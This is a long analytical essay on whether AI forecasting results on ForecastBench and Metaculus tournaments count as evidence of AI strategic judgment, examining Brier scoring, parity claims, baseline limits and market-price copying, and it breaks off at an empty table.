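# AI forecasting performance as evidence on whether AI can exercise strategic judgment

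## What forecasting scores measure and what strategic judgment requires

AI forecasting means using AI systems to assign probabilities to future events, such as the fall of a government, next month's price of a share or the result of an election. Most of these systems are large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude. Many run inside a scaffold, software that has the model search for news, split up the question, forecast several times and combine the answers. By late 2026, the best systems forecast near-term events about as accurately as the best human forecasters, according to ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's public benchmark, and tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus.

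Some people take AI's forecasting performance as a sign that it can also exercise strategic judgment, meaning the ability to choose goals and decide which options to pursue when outcomes are uncertain, feedback is slow and goals conflict. Others think forecasting tests measure a narrower skill. Much of the disagreement is about what a forecaster must do to score well and how much of a strategist's work goes beyond that.

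### Forecasting questions and superforecasters

A forecasting question asks for the probability of a future event, with criteria set in advance for what counts as a yes. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election?" Forecasters use the term "resolution" for settling a question by its criteria once the outcome is known.

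The criteria matter because most predictions are too vague to be proved wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that a claim that something "might happen" fits a probability of either 10% or 90%. A pundit who predicted an event that didn't happen can always say that it nearly did, or that it will happen later.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that they were often overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Later, from 2011 to 2013, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a forecasting tournament with more than 200 questions, on subjects from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. One of its methods was to group the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams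 each year. The members of these teams were the first to be called superforecasters, a term that now covers anyone with a record of unusually accurate tournament forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues report that the original superforecasters' results did not fall back towards the average the following year, as would be expected if luck had put them on top.

### The Brier score

The tournament's organisers ranked forecasters by Brier score, and ForecastBench uses the same measure. For a single yes-or-no question it is

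(f − o)²

where f is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who gives 70% to an event that then happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Had the event not happened, the same forecast would have scored 0.49. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, whatever happens, so 0.25 is the mark of a person with nothing to add.

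The score squares the error so that forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who states 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Stating 100% raises the expected score to 0.30, because the forecaster takes the full penalty of 1 three times in ten. Stating 50% gives 0.25. The true probability always gives the best expected score, a property that statisticians call strict propriety.

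The same calculation shows why a raw score means little by itself. Someone who knew the exact chances would still average 0.21 on events like that one, and almost zero on whether the sun will rise. The blogger Scott Alexander uses the sunrise case in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) to explain why forecasters can only be ranked against each other. That comparison requires giving everyone the same questions or correcting for difficulty.

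Scores are also in squared units, which are hard to interpret. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds recommend taking the square root. An average score of 0.08 then becomes an error of about 28 percentage points, which is the error of a forecaster who always gives 28% to things that do not happen and 72% to things that do. An average of 0.10 becomes about 32 points. The strongest entrants on ForecastBench were close to these two averages in early 2026, so their typical errors differed by only a few percentage points. Real forecasters' errors vary by question, and they are nearly right on some and badly wrong on others.

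None of these scores is a percentage of correct answers. A forecaster who gave 51% to everything that happened and 49% to everything that did not would be on the right side every time and still score 0.24. ForecastBench now ranks entrants by the Brier Index, which is one minus the square root of the Brier score, written as a percentage (about 72% and 68% for the two averages above). This does not change the order of entrants, but the Forecasting Research Institute has conceded, after a reader's objection, that the index is not strictly proper, as the Brier score is.

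A low score requires both calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% probability happen. They discriminate well if they give much higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, imagines a forecaster who only ever says 60% or 40% and whose events come true at exactly those rates. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are close to useless and score 0.24. Barbara Mellers, who ran the Good Judgment Project with Tetlock, told the same class that superforecasters stood out most in discrimination. A forecaster can improve discrimination by reading more or by weighing the same reading better, and the score doesn't show which happened.

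Tetlock describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance in choosing questions for forecasting tournaments. A rigorous question can be settled by a set date with no room for argument. Policymakers care about matters such as the stability of the eurozone or Vladimir Putin's intentions, which can't be entered in a tournament. Tetlock proposed writing clusters of small questions, such as whether China would raise defense spending or clash with Japan over disputed islands, whose answers would each shift the larger debate a little. Tetlock said in 2015 that this was hard and that no one had yet done it on a large scale. The early tournaments also didn't reward people for asking good questions. A plain average also gives every question equal weight, so a miss on an oil price affects the score as much as an equal miss on a war.

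### Macrostrategy and cause prioritization

Macrostrategy researchers routinely exercise the kind of strategic judgment that is hardest to test. They study the large-scale developments that matter most for humanity's long-term future and what to do about them. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes the work in *Macrostrategy research*, an April 2026 review for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. A researcher might sketch how a period of explosive AI progress could unfold, or look for problems that almost no one is working on, such as how to govern resources if civilisation expands into space. Some of the work is moral philosophy, since people have not agreed on how to assess whether one future is better than another.

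Cause prioritization, which means comparing problems to decide where money and effort do the most good, also requires strategic judgment. 80,000 Hours says that rankings of problems rest on judgment calls about deeply uncertain questions.

The 80,000 Hours review places research taste, "the ability to notice which questions actually matter," high on its list of what a good macrostrategy researcher needs. The researcher must also be able to handle messy, ill-defined problems and tolerate work whose conclusions often cannot be checked against reality. Forecasting skill, which the Brier score measures, appears further down, as something that can help but is not always essential. The review says macrostrategy questions may become easier as AI tools for research and forecasting develop, but considers it unwise to count on automating the field soon because AI's abilities grow so unevenly.

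Macrostrategy has no equivalent of a forecasting tournament record. The review instead offers the field's influence as its track record. For example, researchers raised the possibility that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and the AI company Anthropic now has the subject on its agenda. But influence is a poor measure of accuracy, as the review's own example from before the field existed shows. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* warned of imminent global famine. Governments acted on fears of overpopulation, using coercive measures in India and China, but those fears turned out to be greatly exaggerated.

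### What a funder needs beyond a probability

Alexander's July 2026 post describes a case on the border between forecasting and strategy. A few weeks earlier, a group of philanthropists had launched Intercept, a $500 million fund that aims to drastically reduce respiratory infections and eventually eliminate them. Alexander wanted to know its chances and, because forecasters need precise questions, asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would fall by half by 2040.

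An AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch gave a probability of 7%. It took five minutes, cost $8 in fees and cited 212 sources. It reasoned sensibly that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that under Intercept's own plan its more ambitious products are at least five to seven years from market, and that healthy people may not bother with a regular nasal spray. A second AI system, from the company Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5-10%, depending on how one interpreted ambiguous wording in the question. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but no one can score the forecasts until 2040.

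Suppose a funder must now decide whether to add $100 million to the effort. The 7% is a forecast for the world as it stands, with Intercept already in it, but the funder needs to know the chance of success with the grant and the chance without it. Suppose also that success is worth $1 trillion. If the grant raises the chance from 6% to 7%, its expected value is $10 billion, a hundred times its cost. If it raises the chance from 6.99% to 7%, its expected value is $100 million, so it only breaks even. Even if the 7% forecast is exactly right, the funder can't use it to tell which case applies. (The dollar figures and the chances with and without the grant are invented for this example.)

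The useful number is a causal forecast, which is the probability of an outcome if someone acts to bring about a condition and all else stays as it was. A conditional forecast, the probability of one event given that another happens, can be misleading. Donors are more likely to give when early trials have gone well, so the probability that colds halve might be higher given the grant even if the money makes no difference. The funder will either make the grant or not, so only one of the two causal forecasts, with the grant and without it, can be checked against an outcome. Intercept's *Ending respiratory infections*, the fund's launch post, offers some evidence on the effect of money. Before a symposium of about 40 scientists, drug developers, investors and regulatory experts, the organisers asked what the main reason would be if the goal were still out of reach in ten years. Lack of funding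 came first and technical feasibility second. These answers are informed opinion on the right question, though some respondents work in fields that the money would support.

A funder also needs to estimate how much success would be worth. Intercept puts the productivity that the world loses to respiratory infections at $600-900 billion a year, and also hopes for protection against pandemics. The yes-or-no question doesn't capture this value well, because a 40% fall in colds would be an enormous benefit but would resolve as a no. A real halving might also resolve as a no if no one managed to document it. FutureSearch's system listed the lack of routine cold surveillance in the US among its reasons for a low number, so a funder who cares more about reducing illness than about proving the reduction should want a somewhat different figure.

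A funder must also consider what else the money could do. If another charity could save a child's life for $5,000 (again an invented figure), the same $100 million would save 20,000 children. The funder has to weigh those lives against working days without a cold. Two funders could accept every probability in the case and still make opposite decisions because they weigh these benefits differently. Funders do disagree on this. According to Intercept, global health and biosecurity funders had tended to pass over common respiratory viruses because they prioritize pathogens that kill large numbers of people, while colds mostly cause a huge amount of milder illness.

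### Four premises from scores to strategy

Anyone who argues from forecasting scores to strategic ability has to get across that gap. The argument needs four premises.

1. AI matches the best human forecasters.
2. Such accuracy shows judgment, and not only fast research.
3. The skill carries over to causal, long-range and unprecedented questions.
4. Good answers to given questions go far enough towards choosing the questions, inventing options and weighing goals.

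Premise 1 is a matter of measurement. The usual evidence for it is parity, meaning that a test detects no difference between AI and human accuracy. This does not prove that the two are equal. The result also depends on which humans took part. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, and Metaculus compares them with Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their strong records and pays.

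In support of premise 2, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch, 2026) calls forecasting "a robust measure of general intelligence." On the rival view, a system that reads 212 sources in five minutes may match a thoughtful person's accuracy mostly by reading more.

Premise 3 has to extend from tournament questions to questions like the funder's. Dan Gardner, who wrote *Superforecasting* with Tetlock, says in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* that superforecasters have been proven accurate only up to perhaps a year or two ahead. He adds that no one knows how well they anticipate rare, high-impact events, because too few such events occur to measure this. A weaker version of the premise might be enough for some purposes. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that even fairly short-sighted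 forecasters can be useful against catastrophes if their updates guide small policy changes in time.

Premise 4 concerns the work before and after a forecast. Gardner asks the reader to imagine someone wondering, on 1 September 2001, whether there would be major terrorist attacks in the United States in the next six months. Any reasonable forecast would have been a very low probability and of little use, but asking the question would have been an achievement. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that no current benchmark covers figuring out what to ask, though Good Judgment sells human superforecasts and so has a stake in the point. Premise 4 could hold even if answering and asking are different skills. It would be enough if accurate answers took so little compute that an AI system could try out thousands of candidate questions and plans and keep the promising ones.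 FutureSearch's system did end its answer on colds by proposing a softer target and a ranking of sprays, vaccines and air cleaning. In the cold case, the premise implies that a system able to produce the 7% forecast is also close to being able to think up something like Intercept and to advise whether the money should go to children's lives instead.

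## ForecastBench: AI systems against a superforecaster baseline from 2024

Much of the evidence for premise 1 comes from ForecastBench, which its makers describe as the only benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. The human forecasts come from a single exercise in July 2024, and every later report of AI catching up compares a newer system with those same forecasts.

### How the benchmark works

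Researchers can test an AI system quickly on events that have already happened, but the outcomes may be in its training data or turn up in its searches. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from Metaculus, cites such leaks as a reason to distrust papers in which AI beats top forecasters on questions that have already been resolved. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by using only questions whose answers were unknown when forecasts were due.

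Software adds questions to a bank every night. It makes dataset questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, by filling in templates with data from regularly updated series. It takes market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, from four prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Every two weeks the institute releases a new set, now 250 questions of each type. Forecasters give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, each for a different date from a week to ten years ahead. The two types count equally in the overall score.

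For the human baseline, the researchers drew 200 questions and recruited 39 superforecasters, along with 500 members of the public. Each superforecaster had nine days to forecast 20 randomly assigned questions and could take on more. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and discuss them. On average, about eight superforecasters answered each question, though some questions had only three. The median of the superforecasters' forecasts became the baseline.

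In 2024 people and models answered the same 200 questions, so plain Brier scores were enough to rank them. Newer systems answer different questions, so the institute now subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market's price on the day forecasts are due. If the market gave 80% to something that didn't happen, the difficulty is 0.64, and a forecaster who said 70% (a Brier score of 0.49) scores 0.15 better than the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of the benchmark's public data, covers the 57 market questions from the 2024 sample that had resolved by August 2026. It reports that the superforecasters scored 0.083 on these questions and the market 0.100, which gives the superforecasters an edge of 0.017.

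Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster together, from all the results. The superforecasters and the newest AI systems answered none of the same questions, so the model can only link them through a chain of older systems. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that this makes the comparison an extrapolation.

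### From a clear human lead to parity

In 2024 the superforecaster median had a Brier score of 0.096. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worse, at 0.122, about the same as the median member of the public. The gap between the model and the superforecasters was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The models did even worse on questions about pairs of events, which require judging how much one event raises the probability of the other.

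By October 2025 the best model was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with an adjusted score of 0.101 against 0.081 for the superforecasters. The public median had dropped from second place to 22nd. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending that linear trend, they projected that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

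The institute then opened the benchmark to outside teams, and two of their systems soon tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe both systems in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Elon Musk's company xAI averaged eight forecasts from a preview of its Grok 4.20 model, which had web search and a programming tool. Cassi AI, a forecasting company, built a system with more steps. It generates sub-questions, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model turn their reasoning into a final forecast.

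This post again projected parity for November 2026. In March, Kučinskas and colleagues projected it for March 2027, or May 2027 if they fitted the straight line to Brier Index values instead of Brier scores. These projections aren't very reliable, because changing the units moved the date by two months and the lines were fitted to only a few models over about two years.

Parity came sooner than any of the central dates, though within all the intervals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published on 16 July 2026, reports that Cassi's latest system was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On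 a provisional leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters. The institute nevertheless said that the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

On 10 August Cassi's system was still ahead on market questions, with a Brier Index of 76.6 against 75.6. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but had published no results from it by early December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), posted on 19 November, draws on conversations with people at the institute. It still cites the July announcement for the claim that AI equals or beats top humans.

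### Why p = 0.41 does not prove equality

A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The result fits equal accuracy well, but it also fits a modest real difference. When a test has few questions, almost every entrant gets a high p-value. If the superforecasters had answered only ten, much of the leaderboard would be statistically indistinguishable from them.

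The superforecasters' overall score rests on fairly little data, since half of it comes from those 57 market questions. By Dominus's calculation, the 95% interval for the superforecasters' edge over the market runs from 0.002 to 0.035. Cassi's measured lead over them on market questions is about 0.005, and a true difference several times that size, in either direction, could go undetected.

To show that the two are equal for practical purposes, the institute would need to decide what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough resolved questions to rule out anything larger. It hasn't done this. In 2024, the test did clearly detect a gap of 0.026 using the same superforecasters' forecasts, though the gap was easier to detect then because both sides had answered the same questions. The gap is probably no longer that large, but it could still be half that size.

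### The frozen human baseline

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, replied in *Not So Fast* a week after the July announcement. It objects that the institute compares constantly improving AI systems with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked "largely alone, with minimal updating." Good Judgment's own research found that teams forecast better than individuals.

"Largely alone" is an overstatement, given the group stage. But the exercise was modest by Good Judgment's standards. Good Judgment says that even a basic job for a client involves at least 16 superforecasters per question, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives. The baseline probably understates what superforecasters achieve under those conditions, though nobody has measured by how much on these questions. AI systems also can't revise a forecast after the deadline, so the lack of updating affects both sides.

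The age of the baseline matters mainly because markets may have become more accurate since 2024. The adjustment for market questions assumes that beating the market by 0.017 was as hard in 2024 as it is in 2026. If markets have improved, the superforecasters' margin was easier to achieve then than it would be now. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time. Dominus tested whether the 2024 sample had an unusually favorable mix of easy and hard questions, and found that correcting for the mix changed the superforecasters' edge only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

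Published index values also can't be compared directly across dates. The superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their edge over the market had not changed. The index fell because the pool of resolved questions had become harder, and the institute adds the pool's average difficulty back when it calculates the index. The same effect makes AI's improvement look smaller than it was. In April the best AI system scored 75.8, which was 0.5 points below what the market price would have scored. In August Cassi's system scored 76.6, which was 4.3 points above what the market price would have scored.

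Good Judgment says it has not found language models equal to superforecasters in its client work, but admits that the sample is small. It also cited the large leads of Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, but by the summer 2026 season those had shrunk to a statistically insignificant margin (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Some forecasters have changed their minds. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but now considers them close (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). However, de Neufville works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, and so has the opposite interest to Good Judgment's.

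Good Judgment would prefer a new contest in which people and AI systems update their forecasts over time, on questions that real decision-makers nominate. That would be a better test of premise 1. The organisers would have to decide whether to let the human forecasters use AI, which many superforecasters might now do.

### What superforecasters expected

In February 2026 the institute published a survey on when AI would beat the superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In its blog post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress."

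Good Judgment objected to the word "bullish." Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a passage from the full report that the blog post left out, in which many respondents question what the milestone would mean. They cited the frozen baseline and the many questions about weather, sports and finance. One respondent pointed out that with so many systems entering, one would eventually beat the baseline by luck.

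The two sides are mostly describing different answers from the superforecasters. Superforecasters expected an early AI win on this benchmark, but many also thought that such a win would prove little. Citing the 2028 median as expert testimony that AI will soon have superforecasters' judgment leaves out those doubts. The doubts are also harder to dismiss as resentment about losing, because the people who raised them expected to lose.

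### One system against a crowd

When the Forecasting Research Institute shared its October 2025 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that the institute was comparing one model with the median of a crowd. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than most of its members, so the comparison favors the humans. A model that equals the median would probably be more accurate than a typical superforecaster working alone.

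This objection had more force against GPT-4.5, because later leading entries have also combined several forecasts. Cassi's system uses several models, and xAI's Grok 4.20 entry of October 2025 averaged eight forecasts from one model. However, eight runs of one model are likely to share mistakes, and so gain less from averaging than eight people who have read different things. Anyone deciding whether to hire a panel or use an AI system would want to compare the whole panel with the whole system. A comparison with individual forecasters would also be interesting as evidence about judgment, but ForecastBench doesn't report one.

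### Dataset questions and fast lookup

One dataset question asked whether there would be more riots in the Philippines over 30 days than the average for the previous year. A forecaster can largely answer it by downloading the past data and calculating how often such a rise has happened before. The institute agrees that language models are especially well suited to this work. Good Judgment adds that no one would hire superforecasters for it. It also says that AI developers have since been able to study the data sources and question types, which were new to the superforecasters in 2024.

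So the 17 entries above the superforecasters on the provisional leaderboard are weak evidence of judgment. Early rankings there can also be unstable. Good Judgment reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026 but only one did in April, after more questions had resolved. The institute, which waits 50 days before adding a system to the main leaderboard, says its own analysis found the early results robust. All 17 entries are much less likely to fall below the superforecasters than all four were.

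### Market questions and the copier line

The institute puts more weight on market questions because they "often require judgment about novel, one-off events." Good Judgment disputes this too. Two of the institute's examples were whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and past data would help a lot with both.

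A bigger difficulty is that forecasters can see the market's price before they answer. The institute supplies a price from about ten days before the deadline. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the supplied prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A system can do well by staying close to the price, which reflects the traders' judgment, without exercising any judgment of its own.

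Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the supplied price unchanged, and called it the copier line. In August 2026 it was a Brier Index of 70.9. The institute's own test models, which have no search tools, scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% to every question. With the price they scored 68.1, still below the copier line, so their changes to the price made the forecasts less accurate on average.

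Cassi's system and the superforecasters were both about five points above the copier line, so neither was merely copying, though both used market prices. An earlier version of Cassi's system compared its forecast with the market's and had a model reconsider when the two were far apart, which improved its overall score by almost 0.01. The superforecasters also saw prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

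Dominus then tested 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI entries, for a reliable difference from the market price. Of these, 442 did worse. None reliably did better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, which was necessary because a few of 527 forecasters will look good by luck. Only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017) came close. So the analysis does not support the idea that superforecasters have shown judgment on this benchmark that AI lacks.

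Dominus describes the 442 as scoring worse than the price they were shown, which is slightly unfair because the test uses the price on the deadline. That price was more accurate than the older one in the prompts (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the main leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the older price.

Dominus also argues that the two near misses should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference point from the start. It is less reasonable for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it was already leading, largely on the same resolved questions. On this reading, the superforecasters have the better-supported claim to have beaten the market, even though Cassi's measured edge is larger.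 New questions would show whether Cassi's lead lasts.

A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still add information if combining its forecast with the market price gives a better forecast than the price alone. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) tested for this across 25 ForecastBench rounds. It found that leading models added almost no information and did not improve with scale, while the superforecasters of 2024 added far more. The study dates from June 2026, before the institute reported Cassi's lead.

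Good Judgment prefers to cite a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. According to Good Judgment, the AI system relied heavily on market trackers and only matched the market. The newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet identify where the market was wrong. Superforecasters did better, most visibly in September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, compared with the market's low 90s.

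The Fed normally makes eight of these decisions a year, so the sample is very small. The gain in September was also small, because a correct forecast of 100% improves on the Brier score of a market at 92% by only 0.0064. Had there been no cut, the superforecasters would have scored 0.154 worse than the market, cancelling the gains from 24 such successes.

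## Metaculus tournaments: AI bots against professional forecasters

ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, AI bots and paid professional forecasters answer the same new questions each season. These tournaments are small, but they test premise 1 more directly. In 2026 they too stopped detecting a difference between the bots and the professionals.

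### How the tournaments work

In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. A team of ten Pro Forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts, so the bots couldn't copy them in the way that a ForecastBench entrant can copy the market price. (A bot might still find a prediction market on the same event while searching the web.)

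Metaculus then combined each side's forecasts, taking the median on yes-or-no questions and averaging the probability distributions on numeric ones. The bot team consisted of the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros didn't answer. Choosing them by their results on the shared questions would have favored bots that got lucky there.

According to Metaculus, each question in the second quarter of 2025 stayed open to bots for two hours and to Pros for two days. The Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts. They could also use AI tools for research, though those Metaculus asked said learning to work as a team had helped more. Because the Pros could use AI, matching them was harder for the bots than matching people without it.

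### The head-to-head score

Metaculus measures the gap with a head-to-head score. On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, it is

100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the bot team's probability and h is the Pro team's. If the question resolves no, b and h are the probabilities of no. The final score is the average over all questions. Zero means that the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means that the bots did worse.

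In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored -20.03. Reversing the logarithm shows that, on a typical question, the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros gave it. If the Pros gave that outcome a 70% chance, the bots would have given it about 57%. The table applies the same conversion to every season that Wilson lists.

| Season | Head-to-head score | 95% interval | Bots' probability where Pros gave 70% |
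|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | -11.3 | -21.8 to -0.7 | 63% |
| Q4 2024 | -8.9 | -18.8 to 1 | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | -17.7 | -28.3 to -7.0 | 59% |
| Q2 2025 | -20.03 | -28.63 to -11.41 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | -1.25 | -4.87 to 2.37 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | -0.26 | about -7 to 6 | 70% |

The summer interval is a rough calculation from the reported p-value of 0.935. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its interval is wider, so it is less precise. The interval is consistent with a bot team that typically forecast 65% where the Pros forecast 70%, or one that typically forecast 74%. The change in score from spring to summer is also well within what chance could produce (p = 0.784).

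Because the score is logarithmic, a single confident mistake can lower it sharply. If the Pros give 10% to something that happens and the bots give it 1%, the bots score -230 on that question. Over 99 questions, this would lower their average by 2.3 points, which is more than the gap between them and the Pros in spring. The Pros were more accurate on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the averages were close.

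### What closed the gap

The bots' scores fell before they improved. Metaculus introduced multiple-choice and numeric questions in early 2025, and the bots handled them badly. The Pros were also getting better with practice. Competition among the bots got tougher too, and one that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped from 4th of 55 in the first tournament to 82nd of 96 in the fourth. The series has no comparison with Pros for the second half of 2025. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the result for the following spring.

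Between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, the bots improved on every type of question. On numeric questions their score rose from -23.2 to 3.47, which put them ahead of the Pros. They were still behind on yes-or-no questions (up from -14.8 to -2.51) and multiple-choice questions (up from -32.9 to -5.02), averaging about -2.8 across the two types in spring. This might mean the bots are better at working with data than at judging one-off events. But only 21 of the spring questions were numeric and nine were multiple-choice, and Metaculus warns against giving much weight to the differences between question types.

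Better models explain part of the progress. In 2025 Metaculus entered its own simple bots, which did one web search, ran a short prompt five times and combined the answers. One came second out of 96, and Metaculus concluded that the choice of model mattered more than the scaffold around it. Metaculus then surveyed 39 bot makers after the fall 2025 tournament and found that scaffolding made a much larger difference once everyone was using leading models. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of the simple bots reached the top ten.

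The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several research services in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question, and combines multiple forecasts. Metaculus has estimated that a good scaffold helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, though people in the field told Astral Codex Ten that this estimate was too low. Much of what GreeneiBot2's scaffold adds is extra reading and averaging, which may be useful without improving the model's judgment.

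### Level teams and stronger individual Pros

Metaculus also ranks people and bots individually by peer score, which compares each forecaster's accuracy with everyone else's on the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten Pros finished above every bot. Nine did so in spring 2026, and four did in summer 2026.

A team of bots can match a team of pros even though the best individual forecasters are still human, because averaging helps some groups more than others. Averaging cancels errors that members make independently, but not errors they share. Pros who read one another's forecasts probably share many errors. Bots from different developers may share fewer, although they use similar models.

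Averaging forecasts helps a team more when its members share less of their error. In an invented example, 90% of a Pro's squared error is common to all ten Pros, so averaging removes only 9% of it. A typical bot's squared error is 60% larger than a typical Pro's, but only half of it is common to the ten bots. Averaging therefore removes 45% of it, and the bot team ends up slightly ahead of the Pro team. The spring results also suggest that averaging helps bots. The top bot alone scored -4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around -2, though the differences are noisy. Adding weak bots makes a team worse, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored -12.08.

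The closest match for the Pro team is therefore a combination of ten systems, most of them built by rival developers. A person who buys access to only one of them gets less accurate forecasts than the ten combined would give, at least on the spring figures.

The individual rankings probably exaggerate the Pros' lead, because Metaculus ranks by total score and bots often miss questions. Preseen-Chestnut, one of Preseen's bots, came 15th in spring after answering only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average score of 23.16 was higher than those of six of the ten Pros. But its margin of error was about 12 points either way, and the questions it answered may have suited it.

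### The Metaculus Cups

People and bots also compete as individuals in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions on subjects such as elections in Nepal and a possible US attack on Iran. People took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup, and Preseen's bot came third. In July, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that a bot would win the summer Cup at 15%. On 20 August, with questions still open, a bot called laertes led and bots held five of the top ten places. Alexander also cites a September article about the Cup in *The Economist* to support the November claim that AI equals or beats top humans.

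Even a first-place finish by a bot would be weak evidence, because luck has a large effect over fifty questions. The top Pro in the spring FutureEval tournament averaged 25.3 over 99 questions, with a margin of error of about 6.4 points. Over fifty questions the margin would be about nine points, which is wider than the seven-point range that held all ten Pros' averages. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of luck, since strong forecasters tend to gain and lose points on the same questions. Still, only two people and two bots from the spring Cup's top ten were in the top ten partway through the summer, when Preseen-Chestnut was around 40th.

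De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the Cups to exhibition matches. The Cups do show that some bots can compete with very good human forecasters, which few people would have claimed a year earlier.

### De Neufville's case for research over judgment

De Neufville still thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than people's, because language models lack the sense of how things tend to go that people get from living. But de Neufville now thinks this matters less, because human forecasters often use judgment as a shortcut when proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can do the analysis and base almost every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened before.

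Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Cup question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville says a model can do in half an hour what would take a person a week.

If this is right, premise 2 is doubtful, since a bot could match the Pros by reading more while weighing the evidence less well. That would weaken the case for using AI on strategic questions with no good precedents to look up. It would matter less where strategists also use judgment in place of analysis that nobody had time to do. For example, a funder who rejects a plan on instinct might decide better with fifty worked-out ways it could fail.

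### Bench to the Future 2

De Neufville's argument draws on experience with one company's system. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to test part of it. Its benchmark, Bench to the Future 2, uses pastcasting, in which a model forecasts events that are already settled using only documents from before the outcome. The benchmark has 1,417 questions from October 2025, all settled by the end of that year, and a frozen store of about 10,000 web pages for each question. The FutureSearch team tested only models whose training data ended before the questions began. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, seemed to have some of the outcomes in its training data.

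The researchers first had each model do its own research, then gave all the models the same research summaries and no search tool. The table shows the Brier scores (lower is better).

| Model | Own research | Same summaries |
|---|---|---|
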